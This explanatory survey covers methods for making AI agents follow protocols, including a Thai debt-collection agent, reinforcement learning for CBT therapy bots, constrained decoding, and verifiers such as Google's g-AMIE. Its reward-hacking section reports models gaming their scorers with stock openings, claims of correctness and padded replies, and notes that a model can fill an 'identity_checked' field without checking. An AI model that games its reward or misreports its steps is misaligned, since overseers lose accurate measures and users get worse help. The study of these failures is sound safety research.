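Under Thailand's *Debt Collection Act, B.E. 2558* (2015, unofficial translation by the Office of the Council of State), a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may generally ask only how to contact the debtor, and must not reveal the debt. If the debtor's spouse, parent or descendant asks why the collector is calling, the collector may tell them about the debt, but only as much as necessary.

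Anyone collecting a debt for a creditor must give the debtor their own name or their organization's, the creditor's name, and the amount owed. Collectors may call from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays and until 6 p.m. on public holidays. The Act also bans threats, profanity, and messages that falsely suggest the debtor will face prosecution.

A collector must tell the debtor about the debt and keep it from nearly everyone else, so the collector must first find out who is on the line. The Act does not specify this order, but it follows from combining the two duties.

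Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues, at the Bangkok company Amity, built an agent for these calls that can say only sentences from an approved catalogue. Amity's clients keep debtors' data on their own premises and have a single processor with 40 GB of memory, and each spoken reply has to start within about a second. The researchers therefore used a small model, with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They wanted it to follow each creditor's procedure without being retrained.

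### One specification with four uses

Each creditor's procedure goes into a single file that a computer can read, which the researchers call a FlowSpec. A representative file has 15 steps, 7 tools, 35 rules and 57 approved sentences. Software uses the file to

- write the model's instructions;
- define the tools and limit when the model may call them;
- generate example conversations for training;
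- produce the tests.

In most projects, people write the instructions and the tests separately, and the two can conflict, as they did in the τ²-bench airline tasks. A single file prevents this kind of conflict, but a mistake in the file can affect the instructions, the training and the tests at once.

This design gives the model more responsibility than a dialogue manager would. The model receives the steps as text and has to keep track of which step it is on. Its list of permitted sentences covers the whole conversation, not just the current step, so the sentence that reveals the debt is available from the first turn.

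Suppose the agent calls a woman about an overdue credit card bill.

1. The model picks the entry that asks whether it has reached her, and the software fills in her name.
2. She says yes, which unlocks the account lookup.
3. The model looks up her account. The file requires this before the model reveals the balance, and allows it only once per call.
4. The model picks the entry that states the debt, and the software fills in the creditor and the amount.
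5. She asks how she can pay. The model picks the approved answer to this common question and then returns to the request for payment.
6. She promises to pay on Friday. The model records the date with a tool call and ends the call under the correct outcome code.

If her brother answers instead, the model should ask where to reach her and not mention the debt, because the exception doesn't cover brothers. The lock stops the model from looking up her account, but the model can still pick a sentence such as "I'm calling about an overdue bill", which needs no amount. The lock also opens if the system mistakes the brother's "Yes?" for a confirmation.

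### Training on invented procedures

The researchers taught the model to follow procedures by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples. They started from eight base procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls, such as appointment reminders. Software rewrote these into 340 variants that differed in, for example, tool names, identity requirements and limits on repeated requests for payment. The researchers withheld every variant of one debt-collection procedure, which left 297 for training.

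A program that followed each procedure's steps played the agent against simulated customers, producing 2,506 training conversations. The software renumbered and shuffled the catalogue for each conversation. Otherwise, the model might have learned that entry 12 is always the greeting, which would be useless with a new client's catalogue. Training took about five hours on one processor.

The researchers then tested the model on 43 scripted calls under four procedures that were not in the training set. Three of the procedures were related to ones it had trained on, and the fourth came from the withheld group. A call passed only if the model passed every check.

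| Procedure | Calls | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, debt collection A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Related, debt collection B | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Related, not debt collection | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Withheld, debt collection | 21 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 43 | 15 | 40 |

No call that passed before training failed afterwards. But a larger, 27-billion-parameter model from outside the training experiment passed 37 of the 43 calls using only the instructions. The gap between 37 and 40 is small for a test of this size, particularly since the same model passed 8 of the 21 withheld calls in one run and 9 in another. Training therefore seems most useful for making a small model do what a larger one can already do from a prompt.

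Whether a client needs the small model depends on its hardware. The larger model doesn't fit on the 40 GB processor at the usual 16 bits per parameter. At 8 bits it would take about 27 GB and might fit, though it could still be too slow for a phone call. The researchers did not test a compressed version of the larger model, though that comparison would have been the most useful one.

### Understanding the caller and following the procedure

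Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues grouped their main checks by where the right answer comes from. The procedure determines the answer for some checks, such as which tool the model must call at a given step and which outcome code should close the call. Other checks depend on the conversation, such as whether the payment date in a tool call matches what the caller said.

| Procedures tested | Answer fixed by | Before training | After training |
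|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Procedure | 71% | 100% |
| Related | Conversation | 97% | 100% |
| Withheld | Procedure | 67% | 93% |
| Withheld | Conversation | 100% | 100% |

The untrained model could already follow what the caller was saying. It failed mostly because it skipped required tool calls or ended calls with the wrong code. A developer who saw only the overall pass rate might have tried to improve the model's understanding of callers, which would have helped very little. After training, the model said every required sentence under the withheld procedure, but it still missed three tool calls and had three wrong or missing outcomes, the same types of failure as before.

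The sentences also came in the right order, even before training, so the test found no sign of the model revealing a debt too early. This is only mildly reassuring, because the callers followed scripts and communicated in text, so the agent never had to deal with a misheard name. Also, only five of the 43 calls specified a tool that the model must not use, and neither version used one. The test was therefore much better at finding omissions than departures.

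### How much of the law the tests cover

Passing 40 of 43 calls does not mean complying with the law 93% of the time. Software can check only 8 of the 35 rules in the representative file, and the other 27 are ordinary sentences in the model's instructions. The model has no control over the permitted hours or the number of calls. The researchers also point out that each file contains one creditor's interpretation of the law, which could be wrong.

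An audit of the files and the material generated from them found 11 defects. In about 1% of generated conversations, the agent revealed the balance to someone whose identity it had not checked, which the Act prohibits. In 15%, an example of how to recover from an error included an amount the caller had never mentioned. The automatic tests caught both defects.

They missed three other defects. The first was that three procedures treated silence as a success, so a call in which nobody spoke could count as a good outcome. A model trained on such a file learns the mistake, and a test based on the same file marks it correct. The other two defects were misused data fields. In 441 of 970 recorded calls, a field meant for customers contained text from the generating program.

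More test calls from the same file would not fix this problem. Someone who knows the law would have to read transcripts and judge them without the file. Ideally this person would also write some of the test calls, because the people who wrote the file are unlikely to test for a situation they forgot to put in it.

### Training a model that still writes freely

A few dozen approved sentences may be enough for a collection call, but therapy patients raise too many subjects for that. The alternative is to let the model write its own replies and train it to follow the therapy more closely. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) did this for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in *TherapyGym*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely.

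Their scorer is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. The scale rates 11 skills from 0 to 6, such as setting an agenda, asking for feedback and assigning homework. Huang and colleagues left two skills out of the reward because human raters agreed too little about them. They added four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious difficulty with daily life. The reward for a conversation is

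R = Σᵢ (sᵢ / 6) − 0.1 × f

where sᵢ is the score on skill i and f is the number of safety failures.

Under this formula, a model can make up for a dangerous response by scoring higher on skills. One extra point on a single skill adds about 0.17, more than the 0.1 penalty for ignoring a crisis. The paper elsewhere describes the reward as an average, in which case making up for the penalty would take six extra points across the nine skills. A clinical protocol would not allow this in either case. The researchers tried larger penalties but found that they made training unstable.

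Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in conversations with simulated patients drawn from about 13,000 profiles. Each conversation had five messages from each side. Two CBT practitioners on the research team then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which set each came from. The average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57. The average rate of the four safety failures fell from 38% to 20%, but the raters found that the trained model still failed to address a crisis in 20% of conversations.

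When the researchers removed the penalty, the model's skill improved almost as much, but the automatic scorer found unaddressed crises in 70% of its conversations, compared with 10% with the penalty and 60% before any training.

Some of the gain in skill probably came from a weak starting point. The original prompt told the model only to be a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise. In a separate comparison, the researchers left the model unchanged and used software to improve the prompt based on feedback from the same scorer. The average score rose from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 with reinforcement learning, so a better prompt achieved almost three-quarters of the improvement. An operator should try this first because it is cheaper and easier to undo.

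Training the model to imitate human therapists' replies lowered its score to 0.15. Imitation worked for the debt-collection agent because its training examples were designed to follow the procedure, whereas transcripts of real therapy record what the therapists did, whether or not it followed a protocol.

TherapyGym makes a model more likely to use CBT techniques, but it doesn't restrict what the model can write. The trained model could still give a patient a calorie target. The rating scale measures general skill in CBT, so a model could score high without completing the phases of a particular treatment in order.

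### Learning to please the scorer

Reinforcement learning also creates an incentive to please the scorer without helping the patient. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scorer's rating J of a reply as

J = r + B + ε

where r is the reply's true quality, B is the effect of the scorer's biases, such as a preference for long replies, and ε is random error. Training raises J, and if B is easier to raise than r, the model will mostly learn to exploit the biases. This is called reward hacking.

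Reward hacking has occurred in a similar setting. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model at the company Sword Health, using a scorer that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The scorer's ratings rose throughout training, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", a harmless opening that becomes tiresome with repetition. The problem remained when the team trained on several turns at a time. It also remained when they retrained the scorer on examples of the bad habits, and the model developed mostly new ones.

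Other models have learned cruder tricks for raising their scores. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some replies scored high by claiming to be correct. After the scorer was told to ignore such claims, the average score of the flagged replies fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports models that learned to write long, overly agreeable replies. These tricks worked less well on a stronger scorer.

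Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a scorer that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The scorer's most common mistake was to give full credit to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. If a protocol step requires a chatbot both to ask about suicidal thoughts and to give an emergency number, a scorer that makes this mistake would teach the chatbot that it can skip one of the two.

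A stronger scorer made far fewer of these mistakes but did not solve the problem. On the medical questions, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time. When the same judges rated overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, and very little was for avoiding errors or irrelevant material. Many protocols have the same imbalance because it is easier to list what a chatbot must say than every harmful thing it might add.

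Huang and colleagues checked for this risk in several ways. Two models that had no part in the training also scored the trained therapist higher, as did an outside clinician who rated 20 conversations without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers also added CBT jargon to old conversations or lengthened the replies, and neither change raised the score. These results make crude reward hacking unlikely, but they don't rule out subtler habits that the researchers didn't test for. All the patients were simulated, so nobody yet knows whether the training helps real people.

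Developers who train a model on a scorer should keep a separate measure out of training and stop when the two start to diverge. They can also correct unwanted behaviors in the model as they appear. Baldo and colleagues had another model look for suspicious patterns during training and penalize them, which raised the final MindEval score to 3.80.

Ordinary software can score the parts of a protocol that concern the order of actions. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes training with a reward based partly on whether an agent's tool calls followed formal rules. During training, the compliance score rose from 0.51 to 0.77 and the share of correct answers from 0.30 to 0.73. The model also improved on task patterns it hadn't been trained on. A polite or confident tone doesn't affect the software's score. But the model can still exploit a badly written rule, and formal rules can't measure whether a therapist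 has understood the patient.

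## Constrained decoding

A trained model can still generate any token, including ones the protocol forbids. Constrained decoding blocks some of these forbidden tokens. Before the model samples each token, software works out which tokens a formal rule allows and sets the probability of the rest to zero.

The rule usually describes a record that another program has to read. A refund desk may need the order number and the amount in separate fields, and one missing quotation mark can make the record unreadable. The same method can limit a debt-collection agent to the numbers of the approved sentences in its catalogue.

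### From a schema to permitted tokens

Many of these records use JSON, a text format with named fields and values. A schema specifies which fields a record must have and which values each may take. In the catheter chatbot, for example, a developer could make the model label a patient's reply about fever with a record such as `{"fever": "yes"}`, where the value must be yes, no or unclear.

Software turns the schema into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks a position in the text. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes small automata for fixed words and numbers, then joins them into larger ones for lists and whole records. The automaton for the fever record first accepts only the opening brace, the field's name and the punctuation around it. It then splits into three paths, one for each value, which meet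 again at the closing brace.

At each position, a token belongs to the set A of permitted tokens if the record can still reach a valid ending after it. A token may be a whole word or part of one, so at the start of the value A might contain both "unclear" and "un". If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the software draws from

q(v) = p(v) / α if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise

where α is the total probability of the tokens in A. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, "no" 0.20, "unclear" 0.05 and "probably" 0.25. The mask removes "probably", which leaves α = 0.75, and the other three rise to about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Most of the probability of "probably" has gone to "yes", although a nurse might have preferred "unclear".

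A finite automaton can't check brackets nested to any depth, because it can't remember how many are open. For such formats, developers write a grammar, a set of rules for building larger expressions from smaller ones, and the software adds a memory for the open brackets. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that every output that finishes under such a mask is valid. Each permitted token leaves at least one way to complete the text, and the software allows the end-of-output token only when the text is complete. The paper also shows that two grammars describing the same texts always permit the same tokens, though one may take much longer to run.

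The proof does not guarantee that the output will finish. A model could keep opening new brackets until it runs out of tokens. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) also reports endless repetition, more often with smaller models. When Dang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B generate function calls of at most 128 tokens, ordinary masking left almost 5% of the JSON calls invalid. They then also blocked any token after which a valid ending would no longer fit within the limit, and all the calls were valid. Generation took 10% longer than with no constraint, compared with 8% for ordinary masking.

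### Valid beginnings and likely endings

Masking does not give the same results as generating freely and discarding invalid outputs. Suppose a chatbot has to record the next step for a patient, and the schema permits only "no action" and "refer to nurse". The model's first token is "no" with probability 0.6 or "refer" with probability 0.4. Without masking, the model would usually continue "no" with "flushing until a nurse has looked at it", which the schema doesn't permit, so a valid ending follows "no" with probability 0.1 and "refer" with probability 0.9.

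Both first tokens are permitted, so the mask changes nothing at this step and the software picks "no" 60% of the time. It then blocks "flushing" and leaves "action" as the only continuation. The chatbot therefore records "no action" for 60% of such patients, though in most of these cases the model would have given an answer close to the opposite without the mask.

Now suppose the software let the model generate 100 outputs freely. About 60 would begin with a, and 6 of those would be valid. Another 40 would begin with b, and 36 of those would be valid. Of the 42 valid outputs, only 6 begin with a, which is 14%. This is true conditioning on a valid output. In general, it gives the next token the probability

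p(v | valid) = p(v) h(v) / Σ p(w) h(w)

where h(v) is the chance that the model, left alone, would reach a valid ending after v, and the sum covers all tokens w. For a, this is (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14. Masking checks only whether h(v) is above zero.

If every permitted token had the same h, the two methods would agree. Alpay and Senturk prove that the possible error at each step depends on how widely h varies among the permitted tokens. The error can be large even with a simple rule. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of five-digit binary strings, where any string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings. A model that assigns all strings equal probability should produce 00000 one time in 17, but with masking it does so half the time.

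For a short list of values, a simple method is to compute the model's probability for each complete value, such as 0.06 for "no action" and 0.36 for "refer to nurse", and use those probabilities to choose. This isn't practical when the schema allows millions of possible records.

### How the distortion adds up

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) measures how far masking moves a model from what it would otherwise have generated. Each step adds −log α to the distortion, where α is the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens. A step adds almost nothing if the model already favors permitted tokens, but it adds 4.6 (using natural logarithms) if α = 0.01. The sum over all steps, averaged over the outputs that masking produces, equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

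In the patient example, the first step adds nothing. The second adds 2.30 after a and 0.11 after b, so the average distortion is 0.6 × 2.30 + 0.4 × 0.11 ≈ 1.42. True conditioning has a distortion of −log 0.42 ≈ 0.87, the lowest possible for any method that produces only valid outputs.

Masking divides the original probability of a whole output by the product of the α values at its steps. This gives 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6 for "no action" and 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4 for the referral. Masking therefore gives the biggest boost to the outputs where it removed the most probability.

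Reddy and colleagues argue that formatting alone can cause a lot of distortion, because a model that would naturally open with "Ok" has to open with a brace instead. In their example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the result in a one-field record. With masking, it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. They blame the unlikely beginning, but the schema also left the model no room to work through the equation. A large sum doesn't prove that the answer is bad either, since it includes changes the operator wanted, such as the brace.

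### Reducing the distortion

The simplest remedy is to let the model write a free draft and then produce the record with the draft in view. The draft makes the right field values more likely, so the mask has less to change. Reddy and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems from 15.2% to 39.0%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%. This method requires two rounds of generation, and an error in the draft can end up in the record. The mask doesn't constrain the draft, so the operator should keep the draft from the user.

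Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, do both parts in one round. The model reasons freely until it generates a trigger token, and only then does the software apply the mask. This adds 5 to 20 tokens. When an opening brace could trigger the mask, braces in the middle of calculations cut some reasoning short, and accuracy on the math problems fell by more than 30%. Using only the token that normally ends a reply as the trigger almost eliminated the problem.

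Other remedies aim to get closer to true conditioning. Generating freely and discarding invalid outputs is exact, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of attempts is unpredictable. In the patient example, 42% of attempts succeed, so the software would need two or three, but with a complicated schema it might need thousands.

Dang and colleagues instead extend several partial outputs in parallel, regularly dropping the unpromising ones and copying the better ones. A small, simple model estimates the chance that each will end validly, which is the h in the formula above. With 16 partial outputs, this raised accuracy on JSON function calls from 69.7% to about 71.5%. Even the fastest version took three times as long per token as unconstrained generation, a large slowdown for a gain of less than two points.

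A developer can also train the model under the grammar's constraints. In *GrammarRL* (2026), the model generates outputs with the mask on and receives a reward for each complete output, so it can learn to avoid valid beginnings that lead to poor endings. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. Reward hacking is still possible because the mask checks only the form of an output.

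### Whether constraints make answers worse

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Stricter formats caused larger losses, according to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). Reddy and colleagues cite this work and two later papers for losses of 10% to 30%. But some of the 2024 prompts contained mistakes. *Thinking Before Constraining* found that some prompts listed seven possible answers but told the model to choose one of "four", and that one set of worked examples had nothing to do with the task.

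More recent work separates the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested four formats on math, science and logic questions. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, most of the loss in accuracy came from the prompt. In a similar comparison on 500 competition math problems, Reddy and colleagues found that most of the loss came from the mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt and the expected format the same and found that masking matched or improved on free generation. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

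| Study | Open-weight models | Asking for the format | Adding the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 6, from 3 to 32 billion parameters | −3.9 on average | −1.6 on average |
| Reddy and colleagues | 6, from 1 to 14 billion | −0.2 to −5.2 | −9.4 to −27.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 11, from 1.7 to 32 billion | Same prompt throughout | No loss, and gains of up to 17.4 |

The disagreement most likely comes from whether the model could reason before answering. Lee and colleagues used formats with a reasoning field before the answer field. If the math schema of Reddy and colleagues had only an answer field, like the schema in their equation example, their mask forced the model to answer immediately, while a model that was only prompted to follow the format could ignore it and work the problem out first. Their large losses would then be good evidence against demanding an immediate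 answer, but much weaker evidence against masking.

The gains that Nguyen and colleagues report also need careful interpretation. The mask raised Gemma 2 9B's score on the grade-school problems in JSON from 0% to 86.7% by correcting the format of its answers, not by making it better at math. Without the mask, only 0.2% of its answers were in exactly the required format, and the scoring counted the rest as wrong, including answers that a less strict program could have read. This scoring is fair if the operator's software is equally strict, but it is a poor measure of reasoning.

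The 17.4-point gain came from a mask that restricted the answer itself. The task was to join the last letters of four names, and the mask required exactly four letters. In one case a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". With the mask it wrote "oyaa". Enforcing only the JSON format did not improve Llama 3 8B's score when the model could reason first, while requiring four letters raised it from 53.6% to 71.0%. For the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B, both constraints together added less than two points.

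Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of the right answer if the schema permits it. This is consistent with the distortion described earlier. If "refer to nurse" is right in the patient example, masking raises its probability from 36% under free generation to 40%, but it also raises the probability of "no action" from 6% to 60%. True conditioning would have been right 86% of the time. The proof compares masking with free generation and counts every invalid output as a failure, which undervalues free generation when a human reader would have found those outputs useful.

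Newer commercial models seem to have less trouble with formats. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss from JSON in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. With XML, however, GPT-5.4-nano's math accuracy dropped by 59 points with the mask on, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its predecessor did fine on the same prompt, so an operator can't assume that a schema that works with one model will work with the next.

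Most of these tests are very different from a protocol conversation, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calls. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small test that is a closer match, in which four models sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When they blocked the two words and allowed only substitutes such as "favorable" and "disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. Masking therefore probably barely reduces accuracy when a dialogue manager needs a yes or a no, provided the model would naturally use the permitted labels.

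Messages that people will read may need more caution. Lee and colleagues found that asking for LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered the rated quality of models' writing by 4 to 16 points, even after they stripped out the formatting codes. Writing the text first and formatting it afterwards recovered more than half of the lost quality for most models. A chatbot that writes to patients inside a structured record could likewise write the message first and then put it into the record's format.

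### Valid records with wrong contents

Constrained decoding can guarantee that a finished record has every required field and a permitted value in each. The record may be a single word or something much longer, such as the structured clinical notes that the research system g-AMIE prepares for doctors. Constrained decoding can also guarantee that the model names a tool from the operator's list and, if a dialogue manager supplies the protocol steps that may come next, that the model picks one of them.

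The contents can still be wrong. Take the anemia patient whose protocol prescribes a dose increase of 10 micrograms and five iron treatments of 200 mg. The model might produce

`{"dose_change_mcg": 100, "iron_treatments": 5, "iron_mg": 200}`

A dose increase of 100 is valid if the schema asks for whole numbers, but it is ten times too large. A developer can tighten the schema so that the dose change must be −10, 0 or 10, but the model could still choose −10 and lower the dose of a patient who needs more. To prevent that, software would have to apply the protocol's thresholds to the blood tests and permit only the correct value, so the software would be choosing the dose instead of the model.

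Wrong values are common enough to matter. In the function-calling test by Dang and colleagues, every call generated with their method was valid, but at best 71.6% named the right function with the right details. The test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Current models would do better, but the mask can't prevent these errors because it contains no information about the user's request.

A strict schema can even create errors. If it requires a temperature in degrees and the patient has no thermometer, the model has to make up a number. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues does not cover this case, since it assumes that the schema permits the right answer. Developers should include an "unknown" value in any field where the answer may be missing, and decide what the protocol requires when the model uses it.

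Required fields also give only limited protection against skipped steps. If a schema forces every refund record to contain `"identity_checked": true`, the model will write that whether or not it has checked the customer's identity. As with Salesforce's gates, the software should set the field itself.

### A new grammar for each reply

In *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (2022), Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Microsoft tried to constrain the content of replies as well as their form. They built a calendar assistant that derived a new grammar for each reply from the facts behind it.

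Suppose the user asks, "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?"

1. The assistant turns the question into a small program and runs it on the calendar.
2. Hand-written rules examine the program and its result. One rule, for example, covers searches by date and supplies a sentence with gaps for the number of events, the date and the first event.
3. Other rules offer several ways to fill each gap, such as "tomorrow" or the full date. Together they form a grammar of all the replies that the rules allow for this result.
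4. A language model generates the reply under this grammar, keeping the five most probable partial replies at each step.

If the meeting is at 4:00, the grammar contains no sentence that puts it at 5:00. The model chooses only the reply's wording and level of detail. The team wrote the 187 rules within hours, and the rules covered all the reference replies in about 10,000 examples.

Crowd workers then judged replies to 297 requests. The reference replies came from an earlier system, and human experts had checked them.

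| Replies | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Model without the grammar | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Model with the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference replies | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

Without the grammar, the model made false statements in almost a fifth of its replies, even though its prompt contained the correct result. It changed one meeting's time from 4:00 to 5:00 and turned March 3 into May 3. With the grammar, it was about as truthful as the reference replies. The reference replies fell short of 100% mainly because of faulty data, mistakes by the workers and tied votes, so the true error rate was probably lower than the table shows. The team used a small model that they had trained on calendar examples, and a current model would copy times and dates more reliably without the grammar.

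The grammar was better at preventing false statements than omissions. When a user asked the assistant to find any events from the previous March, it replied, "Looks like it." The reply was true but useless. A developer could prevent this by removing short replies from the grammar wherever the user needs details.

A truthful reply can also describe the wrong action. Fang and colleagues describe an assistant that mishears a name and books a meeting with Tara Smith instead of Sarah Smith. A reply that only confirms the booking would hide the mistake, so they suggest having the grammar require the name. A refund desk could similarly require the reply to include the order number and the amount so that the customer can catch an error.

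The method works only where software can compute what is true. It could keep the anemia dose at 10 micrograms while the model explained the change in its own words, as long as the rules allowed enough variation. It would be much less useful in therapy, where little of what a therapist needs to say can be calculated. A grammar loose enough to allow the rest of the conversation would also allow most of what the protocol forbids.

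## Checking each reply or action before it takes effect

Constrained decoding can ensure that a refund record has the right fields, but a verifier is needed to check whether the customer is entitled to the refund.

The chatbot writes a draft, and the verifier compares it with the protocol. If the draft complies, the software releases it. If not, the software usually sends it back with a reason, and the chatbot tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the software shows the user a prepared message or passes the conversation to a person.

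When departures from the protocol are rare, even a good verifier will stop more acceptable replies than bad ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies depart from the protocol, and the verifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will stop 18 bad replies and 49 good ones. This does little harm if the chatbot can reword the 49, but if the software replaces each with a prepared message, 49 people go without an answer.

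### Checks on the wording of a reply

Most verifiers of replies use a language model, because bad advice can be worded in too many ways for software to catch by searching for forbidden phrases. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) combines a model with fixed rules to check a mental-health chatbot's replies. The model answers 15 factual questions, and ordinary software checks whether the reply contains the emergency numbers 911 and 988. Rules written by clinicians then determine from these facts whether to release the reply, add a line referring the user to help, or replace it with a prepared message. The system also reports which rules and facts led to the decision.

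The developers proved seven properties of the rules and tested them on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. This gives much stronger assurance than any test on sample conversations, but only about the rules. If the model gets a fact wrong, a harmful reply can still pass the rules.

*CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a verifier that scores medical answers for safety risk and hallucination risk, and releases an answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. In one example, a user who was always thirsty suspected diabetes. The first draft said the user most likely had type 2 diabetes, while the revised reply explained that thirst can have several causes, such as dehydration.

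In a test on 200 medical questions, a version that made no revisions blocked 61% of its answers, and the full system blocked 0.5%. The full system revised only 0.5% of its answers, so most of the gain must have come from better first drafts rather than from revision. A version with only the hallucination score revised 60.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the full system's figure. The blocking rates also depend on the system's own scores, so they don't show that the released answers were safe.

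### A medical history without medical advice

Google has tested a verifier more thoroughly with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its research system for medical conversations. Diagnosis and treatment planning are regulated and require a licensed professional, so *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), which interviews the patient but leaves the advice to a physician. It must not give the patient an individual diagnosis or recommend tests, medicines, referrals or lifestyle changes for them.

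The interview has three phases.

1. g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and medical history until it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or until it reaches a limit on turns.
2. It asks targeted questions to distinguish between these diagnoses. It updates the list at each turn but does not show it to the patient.
3. It summarizes what the patient has said, asks for corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

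The system prompt forbids individual advice, but worried patients may still ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A second model, the guardrail agent, screens every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects advice, it revises the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to keep the delay short. Both models are Gemini 2.0 Flash.

To test the guardrail agent, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations. They agreed with one another 80% of the time, so even people with medical training found the turns hard to label. The guardrail agent was right about 96% of the time when measured against the two students who agreed most. The developers had tuned its prompt on conversations from the same set, so it may do worse on new ones. At 96% accuracy, a conversation with 13 replies would have about a 41% chance of at least one error,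 if the errors were independent. Some errors would be harmless, such as rewording a reply that was already acceptable.

After the interview, another component writes a structured note with four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. Before the patient hears any diagnosis, a physician reviews the note and message alongside the full transcript, edits them if needed, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

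The physician can do this at any convenient time. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Mo's method catches errors while the patient is still in the conversation, but a doctor has to be available throughout.

### The trial with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a randomized trial with 60 simulated scenarios. Patient actors played each scenario three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians followed the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Another 20 physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 independent physicians then rated the results.

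| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

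The paper does not label the three figures for warning signs. The table assigns them in the order the paper uses for its other results. That order fits the paper's statement that the nurse practitioners and physician assistants drew out key information better than the physicians. Each scenario had ten warning signs, and even a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all ten.

The raters found that g-AMIE definitely gave individual advice in none of its consultations, compared with 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% of those by physicians. Its doubtful cases were mild, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of their blood pressure. One physician told a pregnant patient that they would order blood work before the reviewing physician had agreed to it. Only one rater judged each consultation, which is a weakness because the medical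 students often disagreed.

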